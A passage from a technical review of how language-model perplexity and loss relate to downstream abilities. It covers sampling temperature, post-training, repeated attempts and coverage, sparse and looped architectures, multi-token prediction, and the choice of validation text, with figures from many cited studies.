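Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect to the sharpened diffusion samplers described earlier. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 on the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and found that lower temperatures reduced the entropy of the generated text and raised the loss on human text.

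They also offer a simple theory of why even large models need sharpening. Suppose that a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this at each step shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. In their code dataset $\alpha$ was 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance tenfold. In their two prose datasets it was close to 1, so more data would barely help. Sharpening removes many of these rare tokens directly, but it also removes rare tokens that people use correctly.

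This trade-off is avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can lower its entropy to match its loss, without raising the loss, by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. This would reduce the probability of a token that leads to gibberish, but not that of a rare surname followed by an ordinary sentence. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token.

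### Sharpening by post-training

Post-training changes the model's own distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $q$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a reward $r(y)$ for answer $y$, the ideal result is

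$$q^*(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that was right 30 percent of the time would then be right 76 percent of the time. Preference training works similarly, but the reward comes from people's choices between pairs of answers.

Training a model to answer questions better can make it worse at predicting web text. Suppose that the question "What is the capital of Australia?" appears on web pages, followed by "Canberra" 40 percent of the time, "Sydney" 30 percent of the time and another question 30 percent of the time. A base model that matches these frequencies has a perplexity of 2.97 at that position and, when sampled, answers correctly 40 percent of the time. A post-trained model that assigns a probability of 0.96 to "Canberra" and 0.02 to each of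 the other two answers correctly 96 percent of the time, but its perplexity is 10.6.

Cao and colleagues found this loss of fit in real models. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on answers to requests, lowered the models' entropy and raised their loss on human text. After tuning, the largest models had less entropy than loss, whereas the base models had more. Both changes were greater in larger Qwen2.5 models, but other model families did not show this pattern.

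The researchers describe the higher loss as a loss of diversity because they define diversity as fit to human text. That definition is reasonable if the aim is to cover everything people write, but a higher loss doesn't directly show that a model can produce fewer good answers. Sampling many answers to the same question tests that better.

### Many attempts at one problem

If a program can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running code against tests, a model can attempt the same problem repeatedly. Pass@N is the share of problems solved within $N$ attempts. A confident model gains less from extra attempts because it tends to repeat the same answer.

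With one sampled answer, model A is right 54 percent of the time and model B 70 percent. With three samples, A gives the right answer at least once 89 percent of the time and B 82 percent. Model A, which has the lower perplexity, is therefore the worse choice for a single attempt and the better one for three. Three samples are unnecessary for a yes-or-no question, but the same reversal happens with longer answers.

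In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found a large effect of this kind. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using ordinary cross-entropy, and tested it on 500 other problems. The model had to give its answer without written reasoning.

| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
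|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved single attempts but made repeated attempts much less successful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula for $K$ independent attempts at one problem with a success rate of $p$:

$$P_{\text{pass}}(K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

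If the final model had a 7.4 percent chance of solving each problem, it would solve 71 percent of them within 16 attempts each. It solved 22.9 percent, so most of its successes came from a small group of problems that it solved often.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the decline in success over many attempts to overconfidence. As training went on, the model gave increasing probability to its top answer, and only a small share of its very confident answers were correct. Easy problems contributed most to the decline. By the end of the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems already reduced success over many attempts.

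The figures for 4,000 attempts need some caution, because a model that guesses widely can hit many short numerical answers by luck. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that extra attempts help little unless something can pick out the correct one. Although training minimised cross-entropy, the loss on held-out answers might still have been a warning sign, since it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

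The researchers' remedy is to train on the chance of success within $N$ attempts, by minimising $-\ln[1-(1-p)^N]$ instead of $-\ln p$. This multiplies the usual training signal for each correct answer by

$$w=\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For $N=256$, the factor is 0.88 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01, and almost zero at 0.05. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once 256 attempts are likely to find it. The new loss kept the model less confident and improved its results over many attempts on the mathematics problems and formal theorem proving. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same factor within a more general method and confirms that it equals 1 when $N$ is 1, so the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy.

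### The coverage principle

A different team, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked which property of a base model determines how well repeated sampling will work. They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their answer is coverage. For a source $P$ and a model $Q$, they define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\geq N\right]$$

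Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a whole response. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the source's responses to which the model gives no more than $1/N$ of their true probability, so lower is better, despite the name.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it still counts differences that no longer affect best-of-N. Suppose the source always gives one correct response and a program draws 100 samples. Models that give this response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 will both almost certainly produce it, although their losses are 0.1 and 2.3 nats. Models that give it probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion will probably never produce it, but their losses are 13.8 and 27.6 nats. Best-of-N depends mostly on whether the probability is above or below roughly $1/N$.

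Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. The evidence linking coverage to success in post-training is less complete. Reinforcement learning can reward a response only after the model has produced it, and earlier studies found that best-of-N results strongly indicate how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. But Chen, Huang and colleagues say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

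Low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\leq\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\ln N-1+1/N}$$

The divergence is measured over the whole response, so it usually grows with length. At 1 nat per response and $N=100$, the model misses at most 28 percent of responses. A model that diverges from the source by only 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula then gives no guarantee.

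Models often have better coverage than this limit suggests. Suppose a response occurs once in 1,000 cases and never appears in the 500 training examples. A model that copies the training frequencies gives it zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite, but the model misses only 0.1 percent of responses. The paper's main theorem generalises this example by showing that training for likelihood can produce good coverage even when the cross-entropy is very poor, with no direct dependence on response length. The researchers call this the coverage principle. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly, which is unlikely for human writing.

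The experiments used small Transformers that had to find paths through networks of numbered points. In the first experiment, each network had four valid paths, and the training data always contained one of them. One rule determined the correct path in 90 percent of networks, and the opposite rule did in the other 10 percent. The networks contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

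During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage first improved and then got worse. Every batch contained new examples, so memorisation was not the cause. A simplified calculation shows what probably happened. Suppose that the model only has to divide its probability between two paths, one for each rule:

| Probability of the common and the rare path | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_8$ | Right in one attempt | Right within eight attempts |
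|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has lower divergence and does much better with one attempt, but worse with eight. It is also perfectly calibrated, so fitting a temperature would not reveal the problem. In the real experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

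The second experiment varied path length. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but coverage hardly changed. Five percent of the networks followed a rule that the model could not learn and had two options at half of their steps. A model that guessed evenly between the options would lose 2.8 nats on such a network with eight layers and 8.3 nats on one with 24. The average loss therefore rises with length, but the share of networks the model cannot handle stays at 5 percent.

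Nobody can calculate coverage of human writing directly, because the source's probabilities are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament between candidate models instead. For each model, the evaluator counts the held-out responses to which a given rival assigns at least $N$ times as much probability, and repeats this for every rival. The model whose highest count is lowest wins. Suppose $N$ is 100 and there are two models, D and E. If E assigns at least 100 times as much probability as D to 80 of 1,000 responses, and the reverse is true for only five, E wins even if D has the lower average loss.

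In the first path-finding experiment, the versions of the model selected by the tournament did better over repeated attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence. The tournament needs only the total probability of each response, which anyone measuring perplexity already has, so it could also compare architectures. However, the published test compared saved versions of one architecture on an artificial task.

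## Architectures with equal loss and unequal abilities

Two models can have equal loss on the same text, with the same tokeniser and valid probabilities, and still be good at different things. The loss is an average over tokens, so one model can reach the same value by predicting names and dates better, and another by predicting the results of arithmetic better. Most of the evidence comes from designs that change how much a model can store relative to how much it computes for each token.

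### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, such as an ordinary Transformer, every parameter helps to predict every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only the $k$ highest-scoring of the $E$ experts, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector and $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ is expert $i$. Each token's own scores determine its experts, so this routing doesn't have the look-ahead leak of expert-choice routing.

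The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, and the number of active parameters determines how much it computes per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Sparsity is the share of experts that a token does not use, or $1-k/E$. A model that uses $k=2$ of $E=64$ experts has a sparsity of 97 percent.

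Training compute is roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a sparse model can have more total parameters, or train on more text, for the same compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied sparsity from 0 to 98 percent. With no limit on total model size, the lowest achievable loss fell as sparsity rose at every compute budget they tried. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same in new training runs.

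A team that selects models by loss alone will therefore tend to choose a very sparse one. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) derives design recommendations from the pretraining loss of about 670 models and describes the recommendations' effect on task performance as an open question.

### Experts, facts and reasoning

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that extra experts improve a model's memorisation more than its reasoning. They proved two results for one-layer models. The first is about telling whether a path of two lines connects two given points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. With a fixed number of attention heads, a model needs vectors whose length grows almost in proportion to the number of points, and adding experts does not remove this requirement. The second is about memorising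 $n$ arbitrary labels. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a dense model needs about $n$ parameters, but a mixture of experts needs only about $\sqrt{nm}$ active parameters, where $m$ is the vector length. For a million labels and $m=100$, that is 10,000 active parameters, compared with a million parameters for the dense model.

Small trained models behaved similarly. The researchers trained models on phone books, then asked them for phone numbers without putting the book in the prompt. The largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and a mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. When the task was to find the shortest path through a graph of 50 points, extra experts helped little, and performance depended mainly on active parameters.

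They then trained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens, one set on general text and another on mathematics. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total parameters on questions of fact, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. These models did not have equal loss, so the comparison doesn't show a fault in perplexity. At equal validation perplexity, the sparse models did better on questions of fact and about as well on common sense and mathematics.

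Two later studies also compared models at equal loss:

| Study | Questions of fact | Common sense | Reading or mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Sparse models better | About equal | About equal (mathematics) |
| Abnar and colleagues | About equal | About equal | Sparse models slightly worse (reading) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | About equal | About equal | Sparse models worse (mathematics) |

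The third study, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025), has the clearest case of an ability getting worse as loss improves. It compares models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts lowered both training and validation loss, and scores on TriviaQA (facts) and HellaSwag (common sense) improved as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose at first, then fell as the loss kept improving. The loss on the correct GSM8K answers also started to rise, so the decline was not just due to how the models generated text.

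The reversal appeared in models with many active parameters; in models with few, adding experts helped mathematics too. A separate set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on two programming tests. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores, but neither removed the reversal.

In all three studies, sparse models are relatively stronger on facts. The studies differ on whether this appears as extra knowledge or as weaker reasoning, and the validation text may be part of the reason. Jelassi and colleagues trained and validated their mathematics models on mathematics, so a lower loss meant better prediction of mathematical text. Mathematics made up only about a quarter of Nakamura and colleagues' training mixture, so a sparse model could lower its loss by learning more facts.

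### Too little computation or too little text

Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in mathematics scores. The first is that reasoning needs more computation per token. Models that used more experts per token did better on mathematics even at equal training loss. But switching on extra experts only after training did not help, so the model must learn to use any extra computation during training.

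The second explanation is that the largest models had too little text for their size. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts. With 125 billion training tokens, that means about 6 billion parameters. If this is the main cause, very sparse models might reason well after longer training. The researchers accept that more data could favour sparser designs.

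They also trained a 16-expert model on a trillion tokens. Its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9 to 53.5 percent, but its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8 to 36.3 percent. This is a weak test of the second explanation, because the extra text was mostly ordinary web pages. Judging by the published sizes of the sources, the total amount of text rose eightfold while the amount of mathematics only about doubled.

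*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a result more favourable to sparsity. At equal training compute, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a 1-billion-parameter dense model on reasoning and on the average of 14 tests. By the usual estimate of compute, the sparse models also trained on about three times as much text. The result fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that sparsity helps reasoning when the number of active parameters is small.

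### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times, so it does more computation without adding parameters. Running 12 layers twice takes as much computation as running 24 separate layers once, but needs half as many layer parameters.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that many reasoning problems need many steps but few stored facts. When they trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers, a model that ran a single layer once got none of the sums right. A model that ran a single layer 12 times got 99.6 percent right, almost as many as an ordinary 12-layer model.

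They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The full-size model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. Closed-book questions test memorised facts, and open-book questions come with a passage containing the answer. The last column covers simple artificial puzzles, such as giving the value of *d* after "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b".

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics | Puzzles |
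|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The 12-layer loop had 7 percent higher perplexity than the full-size model but scored 5 points higher on mathematics. This gain was much less consistent than the one on puzzles, where every looped model beat the full-size one. A variant that looped only the middle layers had a lower perplexity, 7.81, but scored just 28.3 in mathematics.

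The last row is the fairest comparison because both 24-layer models have the same number of parameters and need the same computation to run. Saunshi and colleagues added a penalty during training that made successive blocks of four layers similar. Perplexity hardly changed, but the mathematics score rose by 7 points and the puzzle score by nearly 10. With blocks of six layers, perplexity was exactly 7.40, and the scores rose by 1.7 and 8.3 points. A weaker penalty lowered the puzzle score to 42.5 at a perplexity of 7.41, so small differences in puzzle scores mean little.

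The researchers also tracked loss and scores during training. At equal loss, looped and ordinary models had similar closed-book scores, but the looped models did better on open-book questions and mathematics. The researchers do not settle why looping has this effect.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict them. In its experiments, ordinary models beat looped ones under the same conditions, and the margin grew with the number of loops. But the ordinary models had separate parameters for every pass, so their advantage in storage grew too. Saunshi and colleagues' average over 15 tasks, which leaves out the puzzles, shows a similar trend, with scores of 26.0 for the full-size model, 26.5 for the 12-layer loop and 20.4 for the 4-layer loop.

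Looping sometimes improves both perplexity and task scores. In *LoopFormer* (2026), extra loops lowered perplexity and raised reasoning scores. *LoopMTP* (2026) combines looping with the prediction of several future tokens. The resulting model had about 10 percent lower perplexity than a slightly larger ordinary model, and scored 50.0 on general tasks compared with the ordinary model's 46.3.

### Multi-token prediction

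Multi-token prediction changes what a model learns during training. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Transformer with $n$ output layers, or heads, each of which predicts a different one of the next $n$ tokens. Training minimises the sum of their losses. Afterwards the model can generate text with the next-token head alone, and an evaluator computes perplexity from that head as usual. The other heads can speed up generation by drafting tokens for the next-token head to check.

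Multi-token prediction gives more weight to tokens that determine what follows. When a programmer has to choose between two algorithms, the first token of the choice is hard to predict, and so are the next few tokens if the choice isn't yet known. Heads that look ahead therefore have to predict the choice too. Gloeckle and colleagues calculate that, when a model predicts $n$ tokens at a time, such a token has an effective weight of $n(n+1)/2$, while a token that doesn't affect later ones has a weight of $n$. For $n = 4$, the weights are 10 and 4. Ordinary perplexity counts both tokens equally.

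They compared models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of programming problems, with one attempt per problem:

| Test | 200 billion tokens, $n=1$ → $n=4$ | 1 trillion tokens, $n=1$ → $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 30.0 → 33.8 | 40.7 → 43.1 |
| HumanEval | 22.8 → 24.0 | 31.7 → 31.6 |
| APPS (introductory) | 2.8 → 1.6 | 5.4 → 4.3 |

The gains shrank with longer training, and APPS scores fell both times. Models that read bytes gained much more, with their MBPP score rising from 19.3 to 32.3 when they predicted eight bytes at once. On ordinary language, four-token prediction improved summaries but lowered scores on multiple-choice tests. Those tests, much like perplexity, depend on the probabilities a model assigns to given text, so the difference fits the idea that multi-token prediction helps models generate text more than score it.

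However, Gloeckle and colleagues matched their models by size and training text, so the scores don't show a difference at equal next-token loss. Later work suggests that perplexity can reflect at least some of the method's effects. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) found that part of the training signal from the extra heads is mostly noise and interferes with learning to predict the next token. Removing that part lowered next-token perplexity and raised task accuracy at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

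Small models benefit less from multi-token prediction. *KORMo* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model scored higher on average with ordinary training, although multi-token prediction did better on some question-answering tests. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, got better results from small models by training them to predict one token at first and then gradually more. Large models now often use the method. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among those that use DeepSeek's version.

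### The same predictions from different networks

Researchers noticed the mismatch between loss and ability well before these designs became common. Tay and colleagues found that a deep, narrow Transformer did better on tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same pretraining loss. Another early study found that ALBERT, which reuses its layers like a looped model, generalised better than BERT on an artificial reasoning task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe both results in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* and add a more controlled test.

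The researchers generated text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained masked models similar to BERT, then fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal vectors to identify hidden grammatical categories.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
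| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two rows use the same architecture. The table of exact probabilities has the best possible loss but the worst results, because it contains the right predictions but no useful intermediate information about the grammar.

Two autoregressive models with identical output distributions would answer every prompt equally well, even if their internal vectors differed. That difference would matter only if someone trained the models further or used the vectors directly. Sparse and looped models, by contrast, are far from the lowest possible loss, so they can have equal average losses while making different predictions.

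Liu and colleagues attribute their result to flatness, which means that small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Their better models were flatter. But flatness isn't a reliable substitute for task tests. Nakamura and colleagues found that higher learning rates led to flatter models by a related measure, yet lower learning rates gave better mathematics scores at equal training loss. Those models shared one architecture, so models with equal loss can differ in ability even when their design is the same.

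### How well loss predicts task scores

There is also good evidence that loss predicts task performance. For most tasks that Abnar and colleagues tested, a model's loss predicted its score about equally well at any sparsity. Nakamura and colleagues describe two attempts to predict scores for ordinary language models. In one, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss on each task from model size and training data, then converted it to accuracy, with an error of less than two points for medium-sized models. In the other, Gadre and colleagues could predict accuracy only by averaging over many carefully chosen tasks.

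Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others, including task data. The training data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings, the tokeniser and even the choice between a Transformer (Llama) and Mamba generally had little effect. They conclude that developers should choose training data carefully and can freely pick an architecture for efficiency.

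Both kinds of result can hold for the same models. Saunshi and colleagues' main comparison includes ten models, five of them looped. Calculated from the published scores, the correlations with perplexity are:

| Score | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | −0.98 |
| Average of 15 tasks | −0.95 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 |
| Puzzles | −0.71 |

Across looped and ordinary models, perplexity correlates strongly with the 15-task average, partly because the perplexities range from 7.40 to 10.12 and the worst models do badly on nearly every task. This correlation is little help in choosing between the 24-layer model and the 12-layer loop, which have similar perplexities but different strengths.

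An average trend across datasets can also hide a weakness in a specific skill. Llama and Mamba may follow nearly the same trend from one dataset to another, even though Mamba is weak at looking things up in the prompt.

Nakamura and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the advice to choose architectures freely, because the loss on mathematics answers rose while the general loss fell. Their main models all trained on the same data, so a different mixture can't explain the reversal. Adding experts at a fixed number of training tokens changes the balance between storage, computation and training text. Comparing Llama with Mamba doesn't test that change, because the two differ mainly in how they carry information through a text. The advice is therefore least well supported for very sparse models, which developers often choose for their efficiency.

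## When the validation text differs from the intended use

Which of two architectures has lower perplexity can depend on the validation text. *xLSTM* (2024) compares a Llama Transformer with a Mamba model, both with about 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens from the same corpus. Mamba had lower perplexity on C4, a large set of web pages (13.35 against 13.93), but Llama had lower perplexity on program code (2.74 against 2.83).

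Suppose an evaluator builds a validation set from these two sources, with a share $c$ of its tokens from code:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}}+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}$$

| Share of code | Llama perplexity | Mamba perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.93 | 13.35 |
| 20% | 10.06 | 9.79 |
| 50% | 6.18 | 6.15 |
| 80% | 3.79 | 3.86 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.83 |

Mamba's loss is 0.043 nats per token lower than Llama's on web text, and Llama's is 0.032 lower on code, so their average losses are equal when code makes up 57 percent of the tokens. This pattern is unlikely to be noise, because it appears at all four model sizes in the paper.

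A large average lead in perplexity doesn't guarantee a lead in every domain. One version of xLSTM had about 2 percent lower average perplexity than Mamba and about 4 percent lower than Llama. It beat Mamba in 568 of 571 narrower domains but beat Llama in only 486. This is probably because xLSTM and Mamba both have a fixed-size memory, while Llama uses full attention.

Li and Merrill show where such differences come from by comparing two released 7-billion-parameter models, the Transformer Olmo 3 and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid, token by token. In prose, the hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words, and it had almost no advantage on long repeated phrases. In every kind of text they tried, its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. A validation set full of boilerplate and markup would therefore make these two models look more alike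 than a set of essays would.

Even a tie can depend on the text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Mamba and Llama models with about 420 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages:

| Loss on | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| The Pile | 4.02 | 3.89 |
| Five text collections, average | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Correct answers to five tests, average | 3.88 | 4.04 |

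The models tie on the kind of text they trained on, but Llama does better on the wider mixture and Mamba does better on the test answers. A slightly smaller pair shows the same pattern. When both models trained on the Pile instead, they tied there and nearly tied on the answers, so the gap seems to arise mainly on unfamiliar text. The parity experiment, where versions with lower loss did worse on longer strings, is a more extreme case. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the paired models as closely matched, which is a fair summary of their many runs, but the 0.13-nat gap on the Pile is a 14 percent difference in perplexity, larger than the improvement from many new architectures.

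Other evidence suggests that large reversals are uncommon on natural text. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) optimised an architecture for each of several language and code datasets, then trained it on the others. Perplexities differed very little, whereas the same exercise on artificial algorithmic tasks produced large differences. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) splits a Transformer into one stack of layers that stores context and another that predicts. At both 92 million and 327 million parameters, this design beat an ordinary Transformer on web text and on text from outside the training distribution.

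### Paloma: many domains instead of one

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that shows these differences. It covers 546 domains of English and code from 16 sources, including Wikipedia topics, academic fields, 100 Reddit forums and 100 programming languages. Most of the narrow domains contribute about 100,000 tokens to each test split, so a rarely used programming language gets as large a sample as a common one.

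The benchmark also sets rules for a fair comparison. Developers remove any training document that shares a paragraph with the test text, which guards against the kind of overlap that spoiled the last day of Parameter Golf. This check excludes code, because short lines of code often recur by chance. Developers also keep the training data in the same order for every model. Evaluators score each document separately and use bits per byte when the models can't share a vocabulary.

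Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training corpus. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one source and 14 on overlapping papers from another. The first source contains large amounts of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers, and C4's filters remove most LaTeX from the training data. Perplexity on "scientific papers" can therefore depend more on how well a model predicts typesetting commands than on what it has learned about science. The same problem affects comparisons between architectures.

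One such domain can also dominate an average. The source with the bad result has seven domains. If the model had a perplexity of 10 on each of the other six, its average perplexity would be about 55,900. Averaging the seven losses and then taking the exponential would give 45. Both calculations weight the domains equally, yet an architecture that scored 10 on all seven would appear more than 5,000 times better under the first calculation and about 4.5 times better under the second.

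Architecture researchers have begun to adopt the multi-domain approach. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for testing new designs, which ranks them by their average loss over eleven equally weighted domains. Promising designs then go through a longer training run and a set of task tests. In a comparison of eleven training settings on one architecture, the setting with the lowest loss scored 27.9 on the tasks, just below another setting's 28.0. Across all eleven, settings with lower loss tended to have higher task scores, with a correlation of −0.83 calculated from the published figures.

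Equal weights are a neutral default, but few products have users who divide their time equally between eleven kinds of text. A team that knows its users can weight the domains accordingly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{use}}=\sum_d w_d\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

$w_d$ is the expected share of domain $d$ in actual use. The team should set the weights before it sees any results, because in the Llama and Mamba example, supporters of either model could choose weights that make their model win.

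### Choosing text that predicts the tasks

Weighting validation text by subject only partly solves the problem, because a model's loss on text about the right subject may still be a poor predictor of whether it can do the intended tasks. In several recent studies, researchers instead look for validation text on which loss ranks models in the same order as task performance.

The Russian company Yandex ran into the problem while training an 80-billion-parameter model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The team used the loss on documents held out from the training corpus to predict the best learning rate and batch size. As a check, it halved the batch size, which should not have helped if the prediction was right. The model improved significantly on ten benchmarks and got worse on one, with no significant change on 48. The team then compared rankings by loss with rankings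 by average benchmark score:

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If the agreement score counts pairs of models placed in the same order, 42 percent is no better than chance. The new validation sets also raised the predicted learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082.

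The higher figures probably overstate the agreement, partly because the team chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. The models also differed in training settings, not architecture. In the same project, the loss correctly indicated the benefit of two architectural changes. Each lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores in mathematics and general knowledge by several points.

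Two other studies measured loss on the tasks' own text and reached a similar conclusion. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), loss on task examples correlated strongly with accuracy on separate test tasks, while average loss over the pretraining domains correlated much less. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found the same for a code model as its training progressed. Measuring loss on the correct answers is also useful for small models that get almost every question wrong, because their loss can improve long before their accuracy does.

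A team without suitable task examples could search for web text on which models' losses correlate with their task performance. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) measured the losses of 90 models on text from tens of thousands of web domains and found that many of these losses correlated with benchmark scores. The paper used the best-correlated text for training, but the same calculation could select a validation set.

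Such a search finds coincidences as well as real relationships. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a dataset with no connection to the task has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the task's ranking. Among 100 unrelated datasets, the chance of at least one perfect match is 57 percent. An evaluator should check the chosen text on models that were not used to choose it, preferably including the kinds of architecture to be compared. In preliminary results, Magnusson and colleagues found that some sources correlated with certain tasks and anticorrelated with others, so they advise against simply finding a domain that tracks a favourite task and optimising for it.

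Ordinary validation text sometimes predicts task results well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and different ways of stretching a limited supply of text all fell on one curve relating validation bits per byte to task results. Those runs varied model size and data, so they don't show whether a new architecture would fall on the same curve.

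### Compressed models and financial questions

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity on general text predicts performance on specialised tasks. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and measured the compressed models' perplexity on WikiText. They then tested the models on financial classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and on financial questions, most of which require calculations from reports and tables.

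| Version | WikiText perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

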